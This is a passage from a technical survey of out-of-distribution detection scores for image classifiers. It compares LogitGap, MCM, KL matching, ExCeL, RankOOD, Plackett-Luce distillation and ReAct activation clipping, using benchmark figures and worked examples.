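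The main tests used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. CLIP can classify pictures "zero-shot", without training on the classes. It computes one vector for the picture and one for each class name. Each class's logit is the cosine between its vector and the picture's, usually multiplied by 100. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (2022) introduced maximum concept matching (MCM), which applies softmax to these cosines and uses the largest probability as the score. The other rows below use ResNet-50 classifiers trained with cross-entropy. Each cell gives the average FPR95, then the average AUROC.

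| Classifier and known classes | MSP or MCM | Maximum logit | LogitGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet | 78.8% / 77.2% | 77.5% / 77.0% | 75.2% / 79.2% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 37.2% / 89.8% | 48.2% / 89.9% | 34.9% / 90.6% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 57.4% / 78.6% | 56.3% / 80.1% | 55.4% / 80.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 49.1% / 84.6% | 50.1% / 84.3% | 47.6% / 84.7% |

The CLIP row averages NINCO, ImageNet-O and ImageNet-OOD, another hand-checked set of unknown classes. LogitGap\* lowered its FPR95 slightly further, to 74.9%. LogitGap's benefit depended on the version of CLIP. With a ResNet-50 image network, its FPR95 was less than half a point lower than that of MCM or the maximum logit. With the larger ViT-L/14, it was 64.6%, against 70.6% for MCM and 73.0% for the maximum logit. LogitGap also did well when the unknown classes resembled the known ones, as wolves resemble dogs. With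 20 known ImageNet classes and 10 similar unknown ones, its FPR95 was 14.0%, against 22.6% for MCM.

In the CLIP row, FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted as in-distribution. The ResNet-50 rows follow OpenOOD's protocol, so their FPR95 may instead be the share of known-class images flagged as OOD, depending on the OpenOOD release.

### Softmax at a high temperature ranks by the same gap

Full LogitGap, without truncation, is closely related to the temperature step in ODIN. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the largest exponential gives

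$$\frac{1}{S(x;T)} = \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{-(z_{(1)}-z_{(j)})/T}$$

When *T* is much larger than the gaps, each exponent is close to zero, and $e^{-a}$ is approximately 1 − *a*. The sum then becomes

$$\frac{1}{S(x;T)} \approx K - \frac{K-1}{T}\,S_{\text{LogitGap}}(x)$$

A larger average gap makes the right-hand side smaller and the softmax probability larger, so both scores rank inputs in the same order. At *T* = 100, the approximation gives 0.211 for A and 0.204 for C, which match the exact probabilities to three decimal places.

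Liang and colleagues derived this in the ODIN paper in 2017. They called the average gap *U*₁, which has the same formula as full LogitGap. They also looked at the next term in the expansion, which involves the average squared gap and lowers the softmax probability. Among pictures with the same average gap, familiar ones tended to have larger squared gaps, so this term hurt detection, but a high temperature makes it negligible.

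The CLIP results agree with the derivation. When LogitGap used nearly all 1,000 logits, its FPR95 was the same as MCM's to one decimal place: 79.7% on NINCO, 75.9% on ImageNet-O and 81.0% on ImageNet-OOD.

### Why the average logit should stay nearly constant

Full LogitGap also has a simple relation to the maximum logit. If $\bar z$ is the average of all *K* logits, then

$$S_{\text{LogitGap}}(x) = \frac{K}{K-1}\,\big(z_{\max}-\bar z\big)$$

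If $\bar z$ were the same for every picture, subtracting it would leave LogitGap with exactly the same ranking of inputs as the maximum logit. Training with cross-entropy pushes the network towards a constant $\bar z$.

The gradient for each class's weights is the derivative for that class's logit times the feature vector *h*. Those derivatives sum to zero, as in the earlier cross-entropy example, so only weight decay changes the total $\sum_k w_k$. After *t* steps with learning rate η and weight decay λ,

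$$\sum_k w_k^{(t)} = (1-\eta\lambda)^t \sum_k w_k^{(0)}$$

Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, explain the zero sum by a symmetry. Adding the same vector to every class's weights doesn't change the softmax output, so the loss has no slope in that direction. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, study such conserved quantities in modern networks and show how they carry over to training with weight decay.

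Once the total is close to zero, the average logit is close to the average of the constants $b_k$, which is the same for every picture. But with a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0005, about 14% of the original total remains even after 40,000 steps. The argument also fails for Adam, a popular training method that rescales each gradient separately. In a simplified version that keeps only the signs, derivatives of −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which sum to zero, become −1, 1 and 1, which sum to 1.

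The CIFAR-10 network in the LogitGap paper roughly fits the prediction. The paper's averages imply that the mean of all ten logits was 0.8 for CIFAR-10 images and 1.3 for house numbers. The mean isn't quite constant, but the largest logit differed about seven times as much between the two groups.

### Do the gains come from truncation?

If full LogitGap ranks inputs in almost the same order as the maximum logit does in ordinary classifiers, LogitGap's advantage there must come either from the remaining variation in the average logit or from dropping the lowest logits. That advantage is small. LogitGap's AUROC was higher than the maximum logit's by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10, 0.1 on CIFAR-100 and 0.3 on ImageNet.

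The fall in FPR95 on CIFAR-10, from 48.2% to 34.9%, is harder to dismiss. But MSP, which depends mainly on the closest runners-up, already achieved most of that improvement, with 37.2%. Truncation makes LogitGap depend more on those runners-up too, so truncation is the likelier cause. Liang, Hou and colleagues don't list the *N* they used for CIFAR-10, though their rule for small datasets would give 5. They also don't report the result with all ten logits, which would settle whether truncation caused the improvement.

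They did vary *N* for CLIP. On the three sets in the table, full LogitGap had an average FPR95 of 78.9%, worse than the maximum logit's 77.5%. Keeping about 100 logits lowered the average to 74.9%, so the whole gain on these sets came from truncation. Keeping only the first few raised the average to 82.5%, presumably because familiar pictures often have a close runner-up, such as a similar breed of dog. The exact formula mattered less, since squaring the gaps, taking their square roots or using exponentials changed the average by less than one percentage point.

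On easier test sets, however, subtracting the other logits helped CLIP even without truncation. On Textures, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 71.9%, while MCM had 85.8% and LogitGap 85.7%. MCM uses all the logits and ranks inputs in the same order as the full gap, so truncation can't explain its advantage over the maximum logit.

CLIP differs from ordinary classifiers here because its class weights come from text. Its training raises the cosine between each picture and its own caption, but doesn't make the vectors for the 1,000 ImageNet names sum to zero. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (2024) gives typical cosines of 0.3 for matching pairs and 0.1 for mismatched ones, so even wrong classes get positive logits. The level of these logits also varies between pictures. The non-top logits averaged 17.3 on ImageNet and 18.9 on Textures, while the largest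 logit averaged 30.8 on ImageNet and 28.7 on Textures. Subtracting the non-top average from the largest logit increases the difference between the datasets from 2.1 to 3.7.

A small audio test suggests that truncation isn't the only thing that matters. Liang, Hou and colleagues tested CLAP, a model that matches sounds with text, on 25 known and 25 unknown classes of sound. LogitGap had an FPR95 of 17.5%, against 26.4% for MCM. Truncating MCM to the same five logits raised its FPR95 to 27.9%. At a high temperature the two truncated scores would rank sounds almost identically, so MCM presumably ran at a temperature low enough for the logits closest to the largest one to dominate its score.

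### A theorem that doesn't favour LogitGap

Liang, Hou and colleagues also state a theorem that LogitGap's false positive rate is no higher than MCM's if the softmax temperature is above 2(*K* − 1). The proof assumes logits between −1 and 1, as CLIP's cosines are. For ImageNet, the temperature would have to exceed 1,998. *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?* (2023) gives CLIP's default scaling as 100, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.01. Ordinary classifiers can come closer to meeting the condition. If ten logits lie between −9 and 9, the same argument requires a temperature above 162, and ODIN's experiments used temperatures up to 1,000. But at such temperatures the two scores rank inputs almost identically, so neither can perform much better than the other.

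The theorem is also false under a fair comparison, in which both detectors accept the same share of ID images. Suppose there are three classes and the temperature is 5, which is above the limit of 4. Every ID image has the logits (0.5, 0, 0), and every OOD image has (0.505, 0.505, −0.505).

| Score | ID images | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| LogitGap | 0.500 | 0.505 |
| Softmax, *T* = 5 | 0.3559 | 0.3550 |

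Any LogitGap threshold that accepts the ID images also accepts every OOD image, but a softmax threshold between 0.3550 and 0.3559 accepts all the ID images and rejects all the OOD ones.

The proof's conclusion depends on mismatched thresholds, with LogitGap's at least 2(*K* − 1) times the softmax threshold. The top softmax probability is never below 1/*K*, so the softmax threshold must be above 1/*K* to reject anything, which puts LogitGap's threshold above 2(*K* − 1)/*K*. LogitGap's score can't exceed that value in the form the proof uses, which divides by *K* instead of *K* − 1. LogitGap therefore makes no false acceptances because it rejects every image, including familiar ones.

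### Comparing an output with earlier outputs

None of the scores above can distinguish D from A, because they don't depend on which class each logit belongs to. A detector can use that information if it stores examples of the logits the classifier normally produces.

KL matching, which Hendrycks and colleagues tested alongside the maximum logit, stores one template per class. The template $d_k$ is the average softmax output over held-out familiar images that the classifier assigns to class *k*, so it needs no labels. A new output *p* gets the score

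$$S_{\text{KL}}(x) = -\min_k \sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j \log\frac{p_j}{d_{k,j}}$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero when the two are identical.

A detector can also compare logit vectors directly by measuring the distance from a new vector **z** to its *k*-th nearest neighbour among the training vectors. Suppose the cat template equals the softmax probabilities of A, and A is also the *k*-th nearest neighbour of all four vectors.

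| Vector | LogitGap | KL divergence from the cat template | Distance from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 6.5 | 0 | 6.7 |
| C | 2.5 | 1.01 | 8.0 |
| D | 6.5 | 0.02 | 4.5 |

KL matching barely detects the unusual order in D because softmax gives the four lower logits only about 1% of the probability. The distance between logits separates all four vectors, and it flags both unusually high and unusually low logits.

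With ImageNet as the known data, Hendrycks and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 88.7% for KL matching and 87.2% for the maximum logit. KL matching's advantage came from computer-generated blobs, on which it scored 99% against 79%. The maximum logit was better on Textures and Places365. With Places365 as the known data, the two methods had equal averages. Hendrycks and colleagues preferred the maximum logit because it needs no stored data.

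How well KL matching performs relative to the maximum logit seems to depend on the network. Across the six classifiers that Liu, Lochman and Zach tested, KL matching averaged 85.1%, compared with 81.9% for the maximum logit and 85.7% for GEN. With a ResNet-50, however, Liang, Hou and colleagues found that KL matching was about one point below the maximum logit on ImageNet and four below on CIFAR-100.

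Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, tested nearest neighbours in logit space. They also proposed a version that takes class into account. With $d(x)$ for the ordinary neighbour distance and $d_c(x)$ for the distance to the *k*-th nearest training vector of class *c*, it is

$$d_{+}(x) = d(x) + \min_c d_c(x) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{c' \ne c} d_{c'}(x)$$

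where the last sum leaves out the closest class. A high value suggests an unknown input. The score rises if an input is far from every class, and also if it is about equally close to several.

For a classifier trained on 5,000 handwritten digits, the maximum logit had an average AUROC of 76.1% over four unknown sets, including clothing and characters from other alphabets. The ordinary neighbour distance averaged 92.2% and the class-based version 94.0%. With only 500 training digits, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 5.6% on one set of handwritten characters, so it almost always ranked the characters as more familiar than real digits. The neighbour distance had an AUROC of 99.1% on the same set.

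But much of that difference came from the network. Raina and Schmah also trained a Bayesian network, which represents uncertainty about its weights, and averaged the logits over 500 sampled sets of weights. With 5,000 training digits, the maximum logit and the class-based distance both averaged 96.4%. On CIFAR-10, where they started from a network trained on ImageNet, the maximum of the averaged logits performed best of the scores they tested.

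## Does the order of the runner-up classes help?

KL matching barely detected vector D. A detector that uses only the order of the classes can catch this vector because it weights second and fifth place equally, however small their softmax probabilities. For a familiar picture of a cat, "dog" may usually come second and "ship" last. An unfamiliar picture may also have "cat" as its top class, but with the other classes in an order that is rare for real cats. The typical order for a class is called its class rank signature.

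### How ExCeL works

Karunanayake and colleagues' detector, ExCeL (extreme and collective information), adds a score for this order to the maximum logit. In one pass through the training images, it counts how often each class *i* has the *r*-th largest logit among the images that the classifier recognises as class *c*. Dividing these counts by the number of those images gives the probabilities $P^c_{i,r}$, which form the class likelihood matrix for *c*.

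ExCeL then replaces each probability with one of four values, $Q^c_{i,r}$, depending on how it compares with the probability expected if the classes were ranked at random (roughly 1/*K* for *K* classes).

| Probability of class *i* in rank *r* | Value |
|---|---|
| at least *b* times chance | *a* |
| between chance and *b* times chance | 1 |
| above zero but below chance | −1 |
| zero | −*a* |

This smoothing makes the score depend on whether a class's place in the order is typical, unremarkable or unheard of. With 100 classes, most of the raw probabilities are close to 1%, and small differences between them mean little.

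When a new picture arrives, the detector sorts its logits, looks up the value for each class in the rank where it landed, and averages them. Writing π(*r*) for the class in rank *r* and *c* for the predicted class, the rank score and the final score are

$$R(x) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{r=1}^{K} Q^{c}_{\pi(r),\,r}, \qquad S_{\text{ExCeL}}(x) = \alpha\,R(x) + (1-\alpha)\,z_{\max}$$

The predicted class always has rank 1, so its term adds the same constant to every score. Karunanayake and colleagues set *a* = 10, *b* = 5 and α = 0.8.

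The following example for "cat" has only five classes. That is too few for *b* = 5, because five times chance would be a probability of at least 1, so the example uses *a* = 3 and *b* = 2. Each cell gives a made-up probability and the value that replaces it.

| Class | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 | Rank 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.7 → 3 | 0.3 → 1 | 0 → −3 | 0 → −3 |
| fox | 0.3 → 1 | 0.6 → 3 | 0.1 → −1 | 0 → −3 |
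| truck | 0 → −3 | 0.1 → −1 | 0.6 → 3 | 0.3 → 1 |
| ship | 0 → −3 | 0 → −3 | 0.3 → 1 | 0.7 → 3 |

Vector A has the order cat, dog, fox, truck, ship. Each of the five classes contributes 3, so the rank score is 15/4 = 3.75. Vector D has the order cat, ship, truck, fox, dog. Its contributions sum to 3 − 3 − 1 − 1 − 3 = −5, so its rank score is −5/4 = −1.25.

| Vector | Maximum logit | Rank score | ExCeL |
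|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3.75 | 4.6 |
| B | 5 | 3.75 | 4.0 |
| C | 8 | 3.75 | 4.6 |
| D | 8 | −1.25 | 0.6 |

ExCeL easily detects D but misses C, because C's classes are in the usual order and its largest logit is the same as A's. C's runner-up logits are very close to its largest logit, but this doesn't affect either part of ExCeL's score. LogitGap, by contrast, flags C but misses D.

The order can also change when the logits barely change. If the dog and fox logits in A were 2.9 and 3.0, fox would rank second and the ExCeL score would fall to 3.8. A change of about 1 in the fox logit would then lower the score more than the 3-point difference between A's and B's top logits does. With 100 classes, each rank affects the score much less, but many more classes in the middle of the list are nearly tied.

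The choice of α depends on the network too. The rank score lies roughly between −*a* and *a* for any network, while logits have no fixed scale. Multiplying a network's logits by three would leave its predictions unchanged, but the maximum logit would count for three times as much in the ExCeL score.

### Better on far-OOD, slightly worse on near-OOD

In the 2023 preprint, Karunanayake and colleagues compared ExCeL with 21 other post-hoc detectors on the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 benchmarks from OpenOOD. The CIFAR-10 results in the next table come from *RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that all three of ExCeL's inventors co-wrote. Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR95.

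| Known classes | Test | Maximum logit | ExCeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 87.5% / 61.3% | 86.9% / 66.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 91.1% / 41.7% | 91.7% / 40.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 81.05% / 55.5% | 80.70% / 55.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 79.7% / 56.7% | 82.0% / 52.2% |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 82.90% / 59.8% | 82.40% / 57.9% |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 91.1% / 34.0% | 92.0% / 28.5% |

ExCeL reduced far-OOD FPR95 by 4.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 5.6 on ImageNet-200. Near-OOD AUROC fell slightly on all three datasets. The drops on CIFAR-100 (0.35 points) and ImageNet-200 (0.5 points) were several times larger than the standard deviation between training runs, so they are probably not due to chance.

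On CIFAR-100, ExCeL improved detection of Textures but not of Places365, which suggests that the order helps when an input doesn't resemble any of the training classes. A close-up of woven cloth doesn't resemble any CIFAR-100 class. Some stray feature may give it a high logit for one class, but there is little reason to expect that class's usual runners-up to come next. For scenes, CIFAR-100 has similar classes, including "mountain", "forest", "sea", "cloud" and "road". Given a photograph of a valley, the network may well rank "mountain" first and the other outdoor classes next, as it would for a CIFAR-100 image of a mountain.

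The rank score probably fails on near-OOD images for the same reason. A truck from CIFAR-10 resembles the pickup trucks in CIFAR-100, so a CIFAR-100 classifier's runners-up are likely to be buses and other vehicles, as they would be for a real pickup truck. The rank score then adds little except noise, and combining it with the maximum logit lowers AUROC. The order of the runners-up therefore helps most with images that differ from the training classes in many ways, which are usually easier to detect.

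### What "mean overall rank" measures

ExCeL rarely had the best result on a single test, but Karunanayake and colleagues argue that it is the most consistent detector. They support this with its mean overall rank, which averages its places in the rankings rather than its scores.

The detector with the best mean rank depends on how the ranks are calculated, based on the RankOOD paper's figures for ExCeL and ten other post-hoc detectors. One method is to average each detector's near-OOD and far-OOD results on each dataset, rank the detectors, and then average their ranks over CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200 and the two metrics. ExCeL then comes first with a mean rank of 2.25, and GEN, the generalized entropy score, comes second with 3.75. If near-OOD and far-OOD results are ranked separately, GEN comes first with 4.25 and ExCeL second with 4.38.

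The choice of datasets matters more. Adding CIFAR-10 to the first calculation drops ExCeL from first to fourth, because on CIFAR-10 it ranked tenth of eleven for near-OOD detection by both metrics. It may do poorly there because a ten-class network has only nine runners-up whose order could carry information.

Rankings also don't show how large the differences are. On ImageNet-200, only 0.06 points of FPR95 separated ExCeL in first place from the detector in third. On CIFAR-100, the bottom two detectors were one place but five points apart. Averaging the four AUROCs for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 directly gives 84.3% for ExCeL, 84.3% for a nearest-neighbour detector and 83.7% for the maximum logit. By this measure, ExCeL improves only modestly on the maximum logit, even though it ranked first out of 22.

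Karunanayake, Seneviratne and Chawla (2025) add ImageNet-1K in the journal version of *ExCeL*. They report that ExCeL is again among the five best detectors there on near-OOD and far-OOD performance combined, and that it has the best overall performance across the three datasets. This is evidence that the method still works with 1,000 classes. But a top-five result doesn't show how much the rank score contributed, because ExCeL also uses the maximum logit. Comparing ExCeL with the maximum logit alone on ImageNet-1K would show that better.

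### Does a gain prove that signatures exist?

Karunanayake and colleagues argue that if adding the rank score improves on the maximum logit, then class rank signatures must exist. The improvement is evidence that they exist, but the rank score could help in another way.

The rank score uses a different matrix for each predicted class, so its average may differ between classes. If familiar cats average 5, familiar ships average 1, and unknown images usually get the label "ship", the rank score would help detect unknown images even if those labelled "ship" had exactly the same orders as real ships. It would act as a separate threshold for each class, much as the class-specific tail curves did. The classes would still have signatures of different strengths, but those signatures would not distinguish unknown images from familiar ones.

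A simple control would be to replace each image's rank score with the average for its predicted class. If the gain remained, it would have come from differences between classes. A second control would be to compare the rank scores of familiar and unknown images within each predicted class.

ExCeL's lower near-OOD AUROC doesn't prove that classes lack signatures, because unknown images that resemble a known class may share its signature.

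Denipitiyage and colleagues measured the signatures more directly by working out a standard order for each class, then calculating how often each rank held the expected class when all earlier ranks did. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, this consistency was weak even for familiar images. During ordinary training on CIFAR-100, the logits in the middle and lower ranks increasingly overlapped. Training with cross-entropy separates the correct class from the others but does little to keep the others in a sensible order. The pattern ExCeL relies on may therefore be weak.

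### Rare ranks and the size of the table

ExCeL has one matrix per class, with a row for every class and a column for every rank, so *K* classes require about *K*³ entries. That is one million for CIFAR-100, eight million for ImageNet-200 and one billion for ImageNet-1K. As four-byte numbers, the ImageNet-1K entries would take up 4 gigabytes, about 40 times as much as the weights of a ResNet-50. Each entry has only four possible values, so two bits are enough, which reduces this to 250 megabytes. But with the roughly 21,000 classes of ImageNet-21K, even two-bit entries would take up more than two terabytes.

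A larger table also has less data for each entry. Every training image adds one count per rank, so *N* images give *N* × *K* counts for *K*³ entries, an average of *N*/*K*² per entry. This average is 500 for CIFAR-10, 5 for CIFAR-100 and 1.2 for ImageNet-1K.

Small counts are a particular problem with this smoothing, because a single training image with a class in a given rank changes the value from −*a* to −1. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class. If a class has a true 0.2% chance of landing in some rank, we expect one image with it there, but there is about a 37% chance of seeing none. Chance therefore largely determines whether a familiar test image with that placing loses 10 points or 1.

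On ImageNet-1K the effect could be serious. Suppose the order were completely random beyond the first ten ranks. About 30% of those entries would be empty by chance and get −10, even though the placings are not unusual. Familiar and unknown images would hit empty entries equally often, so these entries would not bias the rank score, but they would make it vary between images with a standard deviation of about 0.15. Moving all ten informative ranks from "never seen" to "typical" changes the score by only 0.2.

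This case is pessimistic because real orders are not completely random, but it suggests that counting every rank equally is wasteful. When Denipitiyage and colleagues trained networks on the order, including too many ranks made detection on CIFAR-100 worse, so they used only the top ten and the bottom ten. The bottom ranks are informative because the classifier can be fairly sure about what a picture is least like. A version of ExCeL that used only those 20 ranks would need a fifth of the memory on CIFAR-100 and a fiftieth on ImageNet-1K.

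### Training the order into the network

If the signatures in ordinary classifiers are faint, training can strengthen them, but the detector is then no longer post-hoc. *CRAFT* (Karunanayake, 2025) fine-tuned classifiers to sharpen the rankings they had already learned. In the RankOOD comparison, CRAFT had a near-OOD AUROC of 91.1% on CIFAR-10, more than four points above ExCeL. On CIFAR-100, the difference was only 0.2 points.

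RankOOD trains a new network on one fixed order per class. To find each order, it first computes a table like ExCeL's from an existing classifier, then chooses the order with the highest total probability without using any class twice. In the "cat" example, this order is dog, fox, truck, ship, with a total of 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.7 = 2.6.

The new network learns from cross-entropy plus a loss based on the Plackett–Luce model, which describes a ranking as a series of choices. The model picks the first class with its softmax probability, removes it, picks the second from those that remain, and so on:

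$$P(\pi \mid z) = \prod_{r=1}^{K} \frac{e^{z_{\pi(r)}}}{\sum_{s=r}^{K} e^{z_{\pi(s)}}}$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability for the standard order. Vector A gives the order cat, dog, fox, truck, ship a probability of 0.990 × 0.644 × 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.31. Vector D gives it 0.0008, about 400 times less, although both vectors give "cat" a probability of 0.99. The difference comes from the lower logits, which are no longer negligible once "cat" is removed.

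At test time, RankOOD's own score penalises logits when classes are out of order and compares the logits with levels typical of confident training images. It then weights the ranks using a regression fitted to validation data that includes OOD images. The RankOOD paper lists the method among those that train without outliers, which is true of the network but not of this regression.

On ImageNet-200, RankOOD had a near-OOD AUROC of 85.3% and an FPR95 of 50.1%, both better than any other method in the comparison. (The paper's abstract calls this benchmark TinyImageNet, which is a different dataset in OpenOOD.) On CIFAR-100, RankOOD's near-OOD AUROC was 80.7%, slightly below the 81.05% for the maximum logit with an ordinary network.

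Most of RankOOD's improvement seems to come from its training rather than from checking the order afterwards. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and house numbers as the unknown data, MSP had an FPR95 of 24.2% on an ordinary network. On the RankOOD network it fell to about 15.2%, even though MSP ignores the order of the runners-up. RankOOD's own score lowered it further, to 12.2%, so about three quarters of the total drop did not require an order-based score.

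### Mining the Shadows

RankOOD can make the classifier less accurate, because it requires the same order of classes for every picture of a cat, even one photographed on a boat. *Mining the Shadows* (Denipitiyage, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an Afghan hound that RankOOD classified as a Yorkshire terrier. The remaining classes followed the usual order for terriers, and RankOOD's confidence was so low that the detector also flagged the image as OOD.

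Their paper, published in November, replaces the fixed order with a separate order for each picture. It builds on knowledge distillation, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the probabilities of a "teacher". In self-distillation, both networks have the same design. The teacher gives wrong classes small probabilities, which researchers call dark knowledge. From these the student learns, for example, that the cat in a particular picture looks a bit like a fox.

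Ordinary distillation mostly ignores the lower classes because their probabilities are so small. The new loss, PL-KD (Plackett–Luce knowledge distillation), compares the two networks repeatedly. It draws a ranking at random from the teacher's Plackett–Luce distribution, removes the classes one at a time in that order, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one at every step:

$$\ell_{\text{PL-KD}} = -\sum_{r=1}^{K}\;\sum_{k \text{ remaining}} p^{\text{teacher}}_{k,r}\,\log p^{\text{student}}_{k,r}$$

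Here $p_{k,r}$ is the rescaled probability of class *k* after removing the first *r* − 1 classes. An invented teacher output shows the effect.

| Classes removed | cat | dog | fox | truck | ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| cat | – | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| cat, dog | – | – | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| cat, dog, fox | – | – | – | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Ordinary distillation uses only the first row, where truck and ship together have a weight of 0.04. The last row compares only those two classes. Unlike RankOOD's loss, PL-KD's loss also depends on the teacher's confidence. If truck and ship were at 0.51 and 0.49 in the last row, swapping them would barely increase the student's loss.

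Denipitiyage, Menon and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks for 100 epochs with each method. The table gives FPR95 with LogitGap as the score.

| Test | Ordinary training | RankOOD | Self-distillation | PL-KD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 61.3% | 36.4% | 31.3% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10, far | 41.7% | 23.6% | 20.0% | 19.1% |
| CIFAR-100, near | 54.7% | 59.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-100, far | 55.2% | 58.2% | 53.8% | 53.0% |
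| ImageNet-200, near | 54.8% | 54.2% | 54.2% | 51.6% |
| ImageNet-200, far | 32.9% | 31.3% | 28.7% | 29.1% |

PL-KD halved FPR95 on CIFAR-10 and raised AUROC from 87.5% to 91.9% on near-OOD and from 91.1% to 94.6% on far-OOD. But self-distillation without the ranking loss accounted for 30.0 of the 31.2 points of improvement in near-OOD FPR95. On ImageNet-200 far-OOD, plain self-distillation was slightly better than PL-KD, also when the maximum logit or energy was used as the score. On ImageNet-200 near-OOD, however, the ranking loss accounted for 2.6 of PL-KD's 3.2 points of improvement.

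The score matters as well. On CIFAR-100 near-OOD, the maximum logit did worse after PL-KD training (56.8%) than after ordinary training (55.5%).

The comparison is somewhat unfair to RankOOD, which its inventors had trained for 500 epochs on CIFAR and 300 on ImageNet-200, and tested with its own score. The size of PL-KD's advantage in classification accuracy is also uncertain. The abstract of *Mining the Shadows* reports a gain of up to 5.3 points over RankOOD. That figure relies on the near-OOD results, which list RankOOD's CIFAR-100 accuracy as 72.3%, but the far-OOD results list the same network at 77.3%. If the second number is right, the largest gain is 2.8 points, on ImageNet-200, where PL-KD's 87.5% also beat ordinary training (86.4%).

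### Why a strange picture might reverse the order

Denipitiyage, Menon and colleagues also offer a theory of why the order should differ between familiar and unknown pictures. In their model, a familiar picture of a cat contains features found only in cats, features that cats share with each related class, and background. An unknown picture that looks like a cat has weaker cat-only features and none of the shared ones. They calculate the average logits of a linear classifier trained with a squared-error loss.

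For familiar pictures of cats, the logits of the other classes rank by similarity to cats. The order reverses for an unknown picture that has the features unique to cats but lacks the ones cats share with other classes. Dogs, for example, share many features with cats, and those features raise the "dog" logit on pictures of cats, where it should be low. The classifier compensates by giving cat-only features a negative weight for "dog". In the unknown picture, the cat-only features lower the "dog" logit without any shared features to raise it. Classes less similar to cats need less compensation, so their logits fall less.

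Suppose the shared features add 2 to the "dog" logit and 1 to the "fox" logit, the cat-only features subtract 1.5 and 0.75 from them, and neither affects "truck". A real cat gets 0.5 for dog, 0.25 for fox and 0 for truck. An unknown picture with the cat-only features at half strength and none of the shared features gets −0.75, −0.375 and 0, so truck now comes first and dog last. Vector D has this kind of reversed order.

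The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that unknown pictures have none of the shared features. That may be reasonable for a patterned cloth that resembles fur in one respect. But a lynx would share many features with both cats and dogs, so the theory doesn't cover the near-OOD images, for which ExCeL's order score also failed to raise AUROC. The reversal also holds only on average, and *Mining the Shadows* acknowledges that random variation in the features can hide it in an ordinary network, which fits ExCeL's small gains.

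A second theorem shows that, to a first approximation, self-distillation makes the gaps between the runners-up better at separating familiar from unknown pictures but leaves the gaps between the top class and the runners-up as informative as before. LogitGap averages the gaps between the top class and the runners-up, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it to improve much. Yet self-distillation cut LogitGap's near-OOD FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 61.3% to 31.3%. Something outside the simplified model must explain most of that fall. Applying ExCeL's rank score to the distilled networks would test the theory more directly, because that score depends on the gaps between the runners-up, which self-distillation is supposed to improve.

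## Can the scores be improved by changing the network or reading its features?

Most of the scores so far use only the logits, but the final layer can turn very different feature vectors into the same logits. Suppose a network has two features and two classes, with weights (1, 1) for "cat" and (−1, −1) for "truck", and both constants are zero.

| Picture | Feature vector | Cat logit | Truck logit |
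|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary cat | (3, 1) | 4 | −4 |
| unknown object | (0, 4) | 4 | −4 |

No score computed from the logits can separate these two pictures. Moving a feature vector along the direction (1, −1) changes neither logit. Directions like this make up the null space of the final layer.

A layer with more features than classes always has a null space. An ImageNet ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, so its features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing the logits. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work that changed a picture drastically while keeping the change in its features within the null space. The resulting picture looked unlike any training image, but the classifier remained confident.

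The vision transformer ViT-B/16 has only 768 features for the same 1,000 classes. Unless its final-layer weights are degenerate, one can recover the feature vector exactly from the logits. If a logit score misses a difference between two feature vectors, the logits still contain that difference, so the score's formula must have discarded it.

Researchers have tried altering the activations or logits before scoring, adding a score computed from the features, and training the network differently.

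### Clipping large activations

Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, examined the last hidden layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50. On familiar images, every feature had about the same average activation. On iNaturalist images, a few features had much higher averages than the rest, and such spikes can produce a high logit. ReAct removes them in three steps:

1. Collect the activations for familiar images and set *c* to the value that 90% of them fall below.
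2. For a new picture, replace each activation $h_i$ with min($h_i$, *c*).
3. Compute the logits from the clipped activations, then the energy score from those logits.

Suppose the predicted class has a weight of 1 on each of four features. A familiar picture has activations (0.9, 0.8, 1.1, 0.7) and an unknown one has (0.1, 0.2, 3.0, 0.2), so both get a logit of 3.5. Clipping each activation at 1 lowers the familiar picture's logit to 3.4 and the unknown picture's to 1.5, so the logit can now be used to tell them apart.

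Sun and colleagues also explain why clipping should remove more from unknown pictures on average. If an activation follows a bell curve with centre μ and spread σ, cut off at zero, clipping at *c* lowers its average by

$$\sigma\,\phi\!\left(\frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}\right)-(c-\mu)\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. With μ = 0.5 and *c* = 1, the reduction is 0.04 for a spread of 0.5 and 0.20 for a spread of 1. A longer right tail increases it further. Activations for unknown images had both a wider spread and a longer right tail.

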